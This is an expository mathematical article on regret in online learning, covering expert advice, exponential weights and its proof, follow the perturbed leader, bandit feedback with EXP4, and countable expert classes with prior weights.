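# Regret against restricted classes of strategies, and agents with bounded computation

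## Repeated decisions, experts and the meaning of regret

Online learning is the branch of learning theory that studies agents who make repeated decisions and get some feedback after each one. Examples are a forecaster who predicts every morning whether it will rain and an investor who rebalances a portfolio once a week. The theory makes no assumptions about how the weather or prices are generated. They may follow a fixed probability distribution, drift over time, or be chosen by an opponent who wants the agent to fail. Without such assumptions, there is no way to know in advance what a good total score would be, so the theory compares the agent with a list of alternative strategies. The agent's regret is how much worse it did than the best strategy on the list in hindsight.

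In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing an action's payoff with that of the best action in the same state of the world. The word "regret" seems to come from John Milnor in the same year. Savage disliked the word, which he thought too emotionally charged. In 1957 another statistician, James Hannan, extended the comparison from a single decision to a long sequence of decisions, which is still the form used.

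### The protocol

The game lasts $T$ rounds. The learner is the agent or algorithm whose decisions are being judged. It has a fixed set of $K$ actions. Each round goes as follows.

1. The learner settles on a probability for each action.
2. The environment sets a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst) for every action.
3. The learner draws an action from its probabilities, suffers that action's loss and receives some feedback.

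A learner that always puts probability 1 on a single action is deterministic. If the learner randomizes, the order of the steps matters, because the environment may know the learner's algorithm and even its current probabilities but must fix the losses before the action is drawn. When the action is a guess at a yes-or-no label, the loss is usually 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one (0-1 loss), so the total loss is the number of errors.

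An expert is any strategy that recommends an action each round from the history so far. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, illustrate the set-up with rain forecasts. Every morning a fixed group of experts announce how likely they think rain is, and the learner then announces its own probability $p$. In the evening the learner's loss is $|p - y|$, where $y$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and each expert is scored the same way on its own forecast. The learner's loss equals the chance of a wrong guess for someone who predicts rain with probability $p$.

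The simplest experts recommend the same action in every round, but the definition doesn't require experts to be simple. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard book on the subject, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) allow an expert to be a black box "of unknown computational power" with private sources of information. The learner needs only the recommendations and the losses they lead to.

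### Regret, and a worked case

The comparison class $H$ is the set of experts against which the learner is measured. Write $\ell_t(a)$ for the loss of action $a$ in round $t$, $a_t$ for the learner's action and $h_t$ for the action that expert $h$ recommends. Then

$$\text{Regret}_T(H) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(h_t).$$

If the learner randomizes, the first sum is usually an expected value. Both sums use the losses the environment actually set.

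In this example, three experts predict the weather over four daily rounds. Expert A always predicts rain, B always predicts a dry day, and C predicts whatever happened the day before (the day before round 1 was dry). The learner picks at random among the experts with the fewest errors so far. Blum and Mansour call this rule Randomized Greedy in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. The table gives each expert's prediction with its loss in brackets.

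| Round | Weather | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Learner's probability of "rain" | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | rain (0) | dry (1) | dry (1) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | dry | rain (1) | dry (0) | rain (1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | rain | rain (0) | dry (1) | dry (1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | rain | rain (0) | dry (1) | rain (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Total loss | | 1 | 3 | 3 | | 13/6 |

The best expert over the whole run is A, with one error, so the learner's regret is 13/6 − 1 = 7/6. Its regret against B alone is 13/6 − 3 = −5/6. Regret can be negative even against the full class, because a learner that switches between experts at the right moments may beat all of them.

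Orabona explains why regret subtracts the best expert's loss by starting with an easier game, in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 in each round and incurs the squared error as its loss. If the numbers are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, someone who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and still expect to lose $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. It therefore makes sense to judge the learner only by its excess loss over $\sigma^2 T$. The mean is also the best single guess to repeat in every round. Regret keeps the comparison with the best single guess but drops the assumption that the draws are independent. The subtraction still separates the learner's mistakes from the difficulty of the sequence.

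Regret can be very small in this game. Orabona proves that guessing the average of all past numbers has regret of at most $4 + 4 \ln T$ on every sequence, even if an adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. For ten thousand rounds that is about 41. The proof uses the fact that round $t$ changes the average by at most the order of $1/t$, so the best guess changes little from one round to the next.

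### Why the class must be restricted

No learner can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best sequence of actions, such as "rain, dry, rain, rain" in the table above, which makes no errors. Suppose the labels are flips of a fair coin. Any learner, whatever its algorithm and computing power, is wrong in half the rounds on average, because the history carries no information about the next flip. But one of the $2^T$ possible sequences of predictions always matches the flips exactly. Expected regret against the class of all sequences is therefore $T/2$, or half an error per round, however long the game lasts.

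The gap widens with more actions. In an example from Blum and Mansour, the environment assigns loss 0 in each round to the action the learner is least likely to choose, and loss 1 to all the others. The lowest of $K$ probabilities is at most $1/K$, so the learner's expected loss is at least $1 - 1/K$ per round, while the sequence of zero-loss actions loses nothing. With ten actions and a thousand rounds, expected regret against that sequence is at least 900.

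The same coin causes little regret against a small class. Let $H$ hold just two experts, "always heads" and "always tails". The better expert benefits from any surplus of heads or tails, but the surplus is usually small, so its expected number of errors is about $T/2 - \sqrt{T/2\pi}$. Over ten thousand flips, the learner expects 5,000 errors and the better expert about 4,960. The regret of about 40 is less than half a percent of the rounds, and that percentage shrinks as $T$ grows. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make the general point that most sequences look random to the learner, but they also look random to all the experts as long as there are not too many of them. The hard sequences have a pattern that some expert exploits, and on those the learner has to notice quickly which expert is doing well.

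The restriction limits how rich the class is as a whole, but each expert can be arbitrarily sophisticated. Two experts that each run a month-long climate simulation form a small class, while the set of all $2^T$ fixed sequences is too rich to compete with, even though each sequence is just a list.

A guarantee of small regret ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the best expert in $H$, so if every expert is wrong half the time, the learner may be too. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009) accept this limitation in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments* because an agent without prior beliefs about its environment cannot find the best strategy outright. They ask only that the agent do about as well as the experts around it.

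### Why the learner must randomize

Under 0-1 loss, restricting the class does not guarantee low regret if the learner is deterministic, meaning that its prediction follows from the history by a fixed rule. An adversary who knows the rule can work out each prediction and set the label to the opposite, so the learner errs in all $T$ rounds. Exactly one of the two constant experts, "always 0" and "always 1", is wrong in each round, so their errors add up to $T$ and one of them makes at most $T/2$. The learner's regret against these two experts is therefore at least $T/2$, no better than its expected regret against the class of all sequences when the labels are coin flips. Blum and Mansour give the version for $K$ actions, in which the deterministic learner loses $T$ and the best single action loses at most $T/K$.

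The adversary can do this without watching the game, because it can simulate a deterministic rule and write down the damaging sequence before round 1. For example, the rule "follow the leader" always picks the action with the smallest total loss so far. Suppose one action's losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with both continuing to alternate. From the second round on, the leader is always the action about to lose, so the rule loses 1 every round, while each action on its own loses 1 only every other round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a sequence of this kind to show that the rule fails in general, although the same rule did very well in the number-guessing game, where the leader is the average of past numbers.

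The difference comes from the loss function. Squared error changes gradually with the guess, so a small revision changes the loss only slightly. Under 0-1 loss, a deterministic learner can only jump from one label to the other. If the learner randomizes, its expected loss $|p - y|$ changes gradually with $p$, so it can shift weight between experts in small steps.

The learner has to randomize and also shift its probabilities towards the experts that have done well. If it only guesses by flipping a fair coin, its expected loss is $T/2$ on every sequence, even when it rains every day and an expert that always predicts rain has no loss.

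### What the learner sees and how the environment behaves

With full information, the learner sees the loss of every action after each round. With bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the action it took. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a player learns only what the chosen machine pays.) In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of assigning one of ten labels to each item. If the environment reveals the correct label, the learner knows how all ten guesses would have fared. If it reveals only "right" or "wrong", a wrong guess leaves nine candidates. With two labels, both kinds of feedback would give the same information, since "wrong" identifies the correct label.

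Bandit feedback slows learning because the learner must spend rounds on actions that look poor to find out whether they still are. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) states the usual comparison for exponential weights, an algorithm that weights each action in proportion to an exponential function of its past performance. The algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$ with full information and $\sqrt{TK \log K}$ with bandit feedback. With $K = 100$ actions, the second bound is ten times the first, ignoring constants.

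An oblivious environment fixes all its moves in advance. Weather is a fair example, since forecasts do not affect it. In a reactive environment (also called "adaptive" or "nonoblivious"), moves can depend on the learner's past actions. Examples include an opponent in a game and a market where the learner's trades shift the price.

The formula for regret applies in both cases, but the result is less meaningful in the second. It evaluates the expert on the losses that the environment set in response to the learner, but the environment might have set different losses if the learner had followed the expert from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define policy regret, which uses the losses that would have occurred if the learner had followed the expert throughout. The two notions are the same when the environment is oblivious.

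### Hannan consistency

A learner is Hannan consistent if its regret divided by $T$ tends to at most zero as $T$ grows, whatever the environment does:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{\text{Regret}_T(H)}{T} \le 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The probability here is over the learner's own random draws. Many authors call the same property "no-regret", which is a little misleading because total regret may grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than $T$. A learner with regret $100\sqrt{T}$ therefore has the property, while one with regret $T/100$ does not, even though the second has less regret for the first hundred million rounds. Hannan consistency describes the long run, so the explicit bound matters more to anyone who has to act for a limited time.

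Hannan proved in 1957 that such learners exist for repeated games. He slightly modified follow the leader by adding random noise to each action's total loss and then picking the action with the lowest sum. David Blackwell reached a similar result at about the same time through a theorem on steering the average of vector-valued payoffs into a target set. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) record that Hannan had made weather forecasts for the US Army in the Second World War, partly by searching old records for days that resembled the present one. They attribute the long neglect of his 1957 paper to his cryptic style and notation. Computer scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s. The term "Hannan consistency" may have first appeared in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999), which showed that Hannan's strategy and several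 later ones share a common structure.

None of these definitions takes computation into account. An expert might need a year to compute a recommendation for tomorrow, and a learner that consults a million experts needs a million recommendations each round. Computation is usually measured by running time. A strategy is computable in time $O(g(t))$ if there are a program and a constant $c$ such that, for every sufficiently large $t$, the program computes the recommendation for round $t$ in at most $c \cdot g(t)$ elementary steps. Under a limit of $O(t)$, the number of steps allowed doubles when the history doubles in length, while under a limit of $O(2^t)$ it doubles every round.

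That leaves two questions. For which classes of experts can a learner guarantee small regret, and how small? And if an agent's computation is limited, should it be judged only against algorithms that could actually be run?

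## Proving a regret bound for a finite class

The simplest case is a class of $N$ experts with full information. Over a long game of $T$ rounds, the smallest regret any learner can guarantee is about $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1995 that this value, including the constant, is correct for yes-or-no outcomes. Exponential weights, also called Hedge, achieves it for any losses between 0 and 1, and the proof that it does takes less than a page.

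### The algorithm

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, credits exponential weights to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The learner keeps a weight for each expert. Before the game, it sets every weight to 1 and picks a learning rate $\eta > 0$. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The learner divides each weight by the total of all weights, which gives a probability for each expert.
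2. It draws an expert from these probabilities and takes the action that this expert recommends.
3. It sees how every expert's recommendation fared and multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss in the round.

After $t$ rounds, an expert with total loss $L$ has weight $e^{-\eta L}$. If $\eta = \ln 2$, each error halves the weight. The table shows this version for the weather example above, with the same experts A, B and C.

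| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Probability of "rain" | Weather | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | rain | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 | dry | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 | 2/5 | rain | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 5/7 | rain | 0.29 |
| Total | | | | 2.30 |

The best expert, A, made one error, so the learner's regret is 1.30. Randomized Greedy, which picks only among the experts with the fewest errors, had a slightly lower loss on the same four days (2.17), but it is weaker in longer games. Blum and Mansour can guarantee only that its loss stays within a factor of about $1 + \ln N$ of the best expert's. They attribute this to rounds in which few experts are tied for the fewest errors, because the learner then puts a high probability on each of them. They fix it by leaving some weight on experts with nearly as few errors, and the learning rate $\eta$ controls how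 much. Exponential weights approaches Randomized Greedy as $\eta$ grows, and as $\eta$ shrinks to zero, it picks among all experts at random, regardless of their past errors.

### The proof

Let $\ell_{t,i}$ be the loss of expert $i$ in round $t$, $p_{t,i}$ the probability that the learner follows that expert, and $L_t(i)$ the expert's total loss after $t$ rounds. The learner's expected loss in round $t$ is $\hat\ell_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$. Let $\hat L$ be the sum of these expected losses over all $T$ rounds and $L^*$ the total loss of the best expert.

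The quantity to follow is the total weight

$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_t(i)}, \qquad W_0 = N.$$

Whenever the learner's expected loss is large, experts with a large share of the weight are doing badly, so the total weight drops sharply. But the total can never drop below the weight of the best expert, which limits how much the learner can lose.

The lower bound on the final weight takes one line. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$ and

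$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L^* - \ln N.$$

For the upper bound, look at a single round. Each weight shrinks by its own factor, so the total shrinks by the average of these factors under the learner's probabilities:

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}.$$

Hoeffding's lemma turns this average of exponentials into an expression with the average loss. For any random quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 and any number $s$, the lemma gives

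$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{sX}\right] \le s\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{s^2}{8}.$$

This follows from expanding the left side as a function of $s$ around 0. At $s = 0$ its value is 0 and its slope is $\mathbb{E}[X]$. Its second derivative at every $s$ is the variance of $X$ under some reweighted distribution, which is at most 1/4 because $X$ lies between 0 and 1. By Taylor's theorem, the left side therefore exceeds the line $s\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ by at most $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} \cdot s^2$.

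Now let $X$ be the loss of the expert that the learner draws, and set $s = -\eta$. Each round satisfies $\ln (W_t / W_{t-1}) \le -\eta \hat\ell_t + \eta^2/8$, and adding up the $T$ rounds gives

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \le -\eta \hat L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

The lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound. Rearranging and dividing by $\eta$ leaves

$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

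The proof assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality holds on every sequence. If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, as squared error is, the learner doesn't need to randomize. It can announce the weighted average of the experts' predictions, whose loss is at most the same weighted average of their losses. *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) uses the bound in this form.

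### Choosing the learning rate

With a small $\eta$ the learner takes a long time to drop bad experts, which makes $\ln N / \eta$ large. A large $\eta$ makes it overreact to lucky and unlucky streaks, and then $\eta T / 8$ is large. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where

$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, $\ln N \approx 6.93$ and $\eta \approx 0.074$, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 7%. The regret bound is about 186, or 1.9% of the rounds. If the best expert makes 3,000 errors, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 3,186. Doubling or halving $\eta$ from its best value raises the bound by only a quarter, to 233, but setting $\eta = 1$ raises it to 1,257.

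The best $\eta$ depends on $T$, which the learner may not know. One solution is the "doubling trick", which divides play into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and restarts the algorithm at each block with the rate that suits the block's length. Seldin gives a bound of about $2.4\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for this method, or 636 in the example. Lowering the rate gradually, with $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N / t}$ in round $t$, improves the bound to $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, or 263, and the learner keeps what it has learned because it never restarts.

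The guarantee is much stronger when some expert has a very small loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a learner who knows the best expert's loss $L^*$ in advance can keep its regret below $\sqrt{L^* \ln N} + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$. When the best of 1,024 experts makes 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 31.

The bound gets worse if the learner cannot update after every round. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, consider a learner that must keep the same probabilities throughout each batch of rounds, as in a clinical trial that releases its data only at review dates. In the regret bound, the sum of the squared batch lengths replaces $T$. Updating once every 100 rounds therefore multiplies the optimized bound by ten, to 1,862 in the example.

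### Why only the logarithm of the class size matters

The number of experts enters the proof only through the starting weight $W_0 = N$. Each expert starts with a $1/N$ share of the total weight. The best expert's share grows exponentially with its lead, so the lead it needs to outweigh the rest grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In the example, an expert with 93 fewer errors than each of the others has about half the total weight. With 2,048 experts and the same learning rate, it would need a lead of about 102 errors to hold that share.

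Doubling the class thus costs about nine more errors, and the optimized bound rises from 186 to 195. The learner's work per round doubles, since the plain algorithm updates every weight. With about a million experts ($2^{20}$) the bound is 263, only 41% higher than for 1,024, although there are a thousand times as many weights to update. (If the experts start with unequal weights, the best expert's initial share takes the place of $1/N$.)

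The bound is useful only when $\ln N$ is much smaller than $T$. For example, the class of all $2^T$ sequences of yes-or-no predictions has $\ln N = T \ln 2$, so the bound is about $0.59\,T$. That is worse than the $T/2$ a learner gets by flipping a fair coin, and it agrees with the earlier result that no learner can compete with this class.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

The earlier coin-flip example, with its two constant experts, extends to $N$ experts if each one guesses each label by flipping its own fair coin. The learner and every expert then make $T/2$ errors in expectation, but regret compares the learner with the expert that happened to make the fewest errors.

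An expert's number of errors has variance $T/4$. For large $T$ it is therefore close to $T/2 - \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2} Z$, where $Z$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The chance that a single draw exceeds a large value $z$ is roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$. Among $N$ experts, about $N e^{-z^2/2}$ will exceed it, and this number falls to one at $z = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. The luckiest expert thus has about

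$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\sqrt{2 \ln N} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

fewer errors than the learner expects to make. This is the average regret over all the coin flips, so at least one fixed sequence of labels and guesses causes that much regret, and an oblivious environment could write it down in advance.

The approximation becomes exact in the limit of a long game and then a large class. For 1,024 experts it is slightly too high, since the largest of 1,024 normal draws averages about 3.25, while $\sqrt{2 \ln 1024}$ is 3.72. Over 10,000 rounds the coin flips therefore force a regret of about 162, and exponential weights guarantees at most 186, which leaves little room for a better algorithm. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the exactly optimal strategy, which works backwards from the last round, but it takes too much computation to be practical in general. Their lower bound applies even to a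 learner that has seen every expert's future predictions, so knowing the forecasts in advance doesn't help if the outcomes are random.

The growth with $\sqrt{T}$ depends on the learner having to choose before it sees the loss. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) studies a measure that counts each loss twice, once for the choice the learner made before seeing it and once for the learner's next choice. The best achievable regret on this measure is of order $\log N$, however long the game lasts, and a modified version of exponential weights achieves it.

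### Follow the perturbed leader

Hannan's method of adding random noise to past losses is now called "follow the perturbed leader". *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) presents a short analysis by Kalai and Vempala, which uses payoffs (1 minus the loss). For each expert, the learner repeatedly flips a coin that has a small probability $\epsilon$ of landing heads, stopping at the first head. The number of tails is the expert's head start. In every round, the learner follows the expert whose head start plus total past payoff is highest.

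The analysis compares the learner with an imaginary one that sees each round's payoffs before choosing. Without the head starts, the imaginary learner would earn at least as much as the best expert, because the leading total rises in each round by no more than the new leader's payoff. The head starts reduce its total by at most the largest of them, which is on average no more than $(1 + \ln N)/\epsilon$. In each round, the real learner picks the same expert as the imaginary one with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. This is because the coin tosses are independent, so once an expert's head start is just large enough to put it in front, the expert gets at least one more tail with probability $1 - \epsilon$, and its lead is then too large for one round to overturn.

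Regret is therefore at most $\epsilon T + (1 + \ln N)/\epsilon$. The best choice of $\epsilon$ reduces this bound to $2\sqrt{T(1 + \ln N)}$, which is 563 in the running example. The bound has the same order as the one for exponential weights but a larger constant. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution and the learner draws it afresh each round, each expert is the perturbed leader with exactly the probability that exponential weights would assign it. With perturbation, the learner only has to find the leader, which for some large classes is much easier than updating every weight.

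### When the learner sees only its own loss

With bandit feedback, step 3 of exponential weights is impossible, because the learner doesn't know how the other actions would have fared. It can estimate their losses instead. Let $q_t(a)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$ in round $t$. After the round it sets

$$\tilde\ell_t(a) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(a)/q_t(a) & \text{if it took action } a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

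Suppose an action has loss 0.5 and the learner takes it with probability 0.1. The estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.5, the true loss. The estimate for any other action with positive probability is also right on average, though a single estimate can be far off.

EXP4, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire proposed in 2002, runs exponential weights on these estimates instead of the true losses. Each round goes as follows.

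1. The learner computes a probability for each expert from the expert's total estimated loss.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the experts that recommend the same action, which gives $q_t(a)$, and draws an action.
3. If the action's loss is $\ell$, it adds $\ell/q_t(a)$ to the estimated loss of every expert that recommended this action. The other experts' totals stay the same.

Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, since an estimate can be much larger than 1. Seldin instead uses the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, which holds for all $x \ge 0$. The rest of the proof goes through as before, and the regret is at most $\ln N/\eta$ plus $\eta/2$ times the sum over rounds of the expected value of $\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\tilde\ell_{t,i}^2$, where $\tilde\ell_{t,i}$ is the estimated loss of expert $i$. If the learner takes action $a$, this sum equals $q_t(a)$ times $(\ell_t(a)/q_t(a))^2$, or $\ell_t(a)^2/q_t(a)$.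 That may be huge for an unlikely action, but the learner takes the action only with probability $q_t(a)$. The probability cancels the denominator, and the average over $K$ actions is at most $K$. Hence

$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is } \sqrt{2KT \ln N} \text{ for the best } \eta.$$

With ten actions, 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1,177, or about 12% of the rounds. With full information, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 1.9% of the rounds, and this learner would need 400,000 rounds to reach the same percentage. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts, because each observed loss applies to every expert that recommended the action. If the learner treated each expert as a separate action, $N$ would replace $K$ and the bound would be 11,914, which is more than the number of rounds.

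Some dependence on $K$ is unavoidable. In $T$ rounds a learner can try each action only about $T/K$ times on average, too few to detect that one of them is better by about $\sqrt{K/T}$, so regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is unavoidable even without experts. For years it was unclear how much the number of experts, $N$, adds to this regret. Kale improved the upper bound in 2014 to order $\sqrt{KT \ln(N/K)}$, while the best lower bound, from 2016, was of order $\sqrt{KT \ln N / \ln K}$ and was conjectured to be tight. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, refuted the conjecture by proving a lower bound that matches Kale's upper bound.

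Their construction splits the experts into about $K/2$ groups, each with two actions. In every round, exactly one action in each group is right. One expert is right with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$, and the rest guess at random. To tell whether a group contains this expert, the learner must play the group's actions for about $\ln(N/K)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. It can study only one group at a time, so it needs about $K \ln(N/K)/\epsilon^2$ rounds in all. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that this exceeds $T$, the learner never finds the good expert and its regret is of order $\epsilon T$, which works out to $\sqrt{KT \ln(N/K)}$. The environment in this proof is reactive, since it renews a group's advice only after the learner plays one of that group's actions. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the bound also holds for oblivious environments.

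The change from $\ln N$ to $\ln(N/K)$ matters most when there are only a few more experts than actions. For ten actions and 1,024 experts, it reduces the square root by less than a fifth, and the larger constants in the known bound outweigh this reduction. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves an explicit bound that is 2,685 in the example, more than twice EXP4's. For experts who often agree, the paper proves a more useful bound, which replaces $K$ with a measure of how much their recommendations differ. This measure is zero in any round where they all recommend the same thing.

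EXP4 still keeps a weight for every expert, but perturbation can avoid this under bandit feedback too. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) studies experts that choose an action from a description of the current situation, such as a patient's test results. The learner never lists the experts. It adds noise to their scores on randomly sampled situations and calls an optimization oracle, a subroutine that returns the lowest total loss any expert in the class achieves on given data. Earlier methods of this kind had regret of order $T^{2/3}$ when the losses could be arbitrary. The new method's regret bound is within a logarithmic factor of EXP4's $\sqrt{KT \ln N}$, provided that the situations are independent draws from a distribution the learner can sample and that the environment fixes its loss functions in advance.

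## Infinite classes, prior weights and dimension

The bound $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ gives no guarantee for an infinite class, because $\ln N$ is then infinite. One such class might contain a forecaster for every polynomial degree, and another might contain the rule "predict rain if the air pressure is below $a$" for every real number $a$. If the class is countable, meaning that its experts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner can give them unequal starting weights, and its regret against each expert then depends on that expert's starting weight. The real numbers can't be numbered this way, so the class of air-pressure rules is uncountable. A learner can still have small regret against an uncountable class if the environment soon runs out of situations on which the experts that fit the outcomes so far disagree. The Littlestone dimension measures how long that takes.

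### Unequal starting weights

The learner gives each expert $i$ a prior weight $w_i > 0$, with the weights summing to at most one. Poland and Hutter (2005) point out in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* that the weights cannot all be equal, because there is no uniform distribution over an infinite list. One workable choice, from Hutter and Poland (2005), *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, amounts to $w_i = e^{-1/2}/i^2$, which sums to 0.998. The learner then runs exponential weights as before, so expert $i$ with total loss $L$ has weight $w_i e^{-\eta L}$.

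Only the lower bound in the proof changes. The starting total $W_0$ is now at most 1 instead of $N$, and the final total is at least the final weight of any single expert, so

$$\ln \frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L_T(i) - \ln \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The upper bound, $-\eta \hat L + \eta^2 T/8$, depends only on how much the total shrinks in each round, so it still holds. Together they give, for every expert $i$,

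$$\hat L - L_T(i) \le \frac{\ln(1/w_i)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Equal weights $w_i = 1/N$ give the earlier bound. Poland and Hutter call $\ln(1/w_i)$ the expert's complexity. With weights proportional to $1/i^2$, the thousandth expert has complexity 14.3 and the millionth 28.1, so having a good expert far down the list adds little to the learner's regret.

If the experts are programs, a natural choice is $w_i = 2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits. These weights sum to at most one if no program is the beginning of another. If a coin flip determines each bit, the chance of producing a particular 500-bit program is $2^{-500}$, which is its weight. A sequence of flips can produce at most one program, so the chances add up to at most one.

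A 500-bit program has complexity $500 \ln 2 \approx 347$. With $\eta$ tuned to that program, the regret bound is $\sqrt{347\,T/2}$. For a million rounds this is about 13,200, or 1.3% of the rounds. For a thousand rounds it is 416, which guarantees little, because the learner may make 416 errors even if the program makes none, and flipping a coin would make only 500 on average.

The guarantee covers each expert separately, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole class. For example, the class of all prediction sequences with only finitely many 1s is countable, so a learner that gives every sequence some weight and lowers $\eta$ over time has vanishing regret per round against each of them. But for any $T$, one of the sequences matches the first $T$ labels. If the labels are coin flips, the learner's expected regret against the best sequence is therefore $T/2$, just as it is against the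 class of all sequences. Both results hold because the best sequence keeps changing as $T$ grows, and its weight keeps shrinking.

### No learning rate suits every expert

The best $\eta$ for expert $i$ is $\sqrt{8\ln(1/w_i)/T}$, but the learner doesn't know which expert will turn out best. The table gives regret bounds over a million rounds for programs of three lengths.

| Program length | $\eta$ tuned to this length | $\eta$ tuned to 10 bits | $\eta$ tuned to 500 bits | 21 copies and a master |
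|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,900 | 1,900 | 6,700 | 3,100 |
| 100 bits | 5,900 | 10,200 | 7,900 | 7,200 |
| 500 bits | 13,200 | 47,500 | 13,200 | 14,400 |

If the learning rate ignores complexity, as $\eta = \sqrt{8/T}$ does, the bound is $(1 + \ln(1/w_i))\sqrt{T/8}$. This grows in proportion to the complexity rather than to its square root, and for the 500-bit program it is about 123,000. Hutter and Poland found the same gap when they extended follow the perturbed leader to countable classes. For an expert with complexity $k$ and loss $L$, their basic algorithm has regret of order $k\sqrt{L}$. They needed a hierarchy of experts to reduce this to $\sqrt{kL}$.

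The last column of the table comes from a simple hierarchy. The learner runs 21 copies of exponential weights, tuned to programs of 1, 2, 4, … and $2^{20}$ bits. A master algorithm, also exponential weights, treats the copies as its experts. The master's regret against the best copy is at most $\sqrt{T \ln 21/2} \approx 1{,}234$, and some copy's rate is close to right for every length that matters. (For longer programs, the bound exceeds $T/2$ even with the ideal rate.)

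Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), in *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm*, consider this solution impractical for large classes because every copy has to update every weight. Their algorithm, NormalHedge, needs only one copy and has no learning rate to set. After each round, it does the following:

1. It computes $R_i$, its regret so far against each expert $i$, and replaces negative values with zero.
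2. It finds the number $c$ for which the average of $e^{R_i^2/2c}$ over all experts equals $e$.
3. It sets the probability of each expert in proportion to $R_i\, e^{R_i^2/2c}$.

An expert that has done worse than the learner therefore gets probability zero. The guarantee compares the learner with the $\epsilon$-quantile expert, the one at position $\epsilon N$ when the $N$ experts are ranked from lowest to highest loss. In long games, NormalHedge's regret against this expert is at most about $\sqrt{3T(1 + \ln(1/\epsilon))}$, for all values of $\epsilon$ at once. Here $\epsilon$ acts as a prior weight, because if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the class consists of identical copies of one expert, the bound applies to that expert.

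The original bound also has a term that grows with $N$, which matters if $N$ is huge. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) introduces AdaNormalHedge, a version that accepts unequal prior weights and whose quantile bound doesn't contain $N$. The bound's leading term is $\sqrt{3T\ln(1/\epsilon)}$, about 2.4 times the bound with the ideal learning rate. That factor is the same for simple and complex experts, whereas a badly chosen fixed rate can make the bound worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

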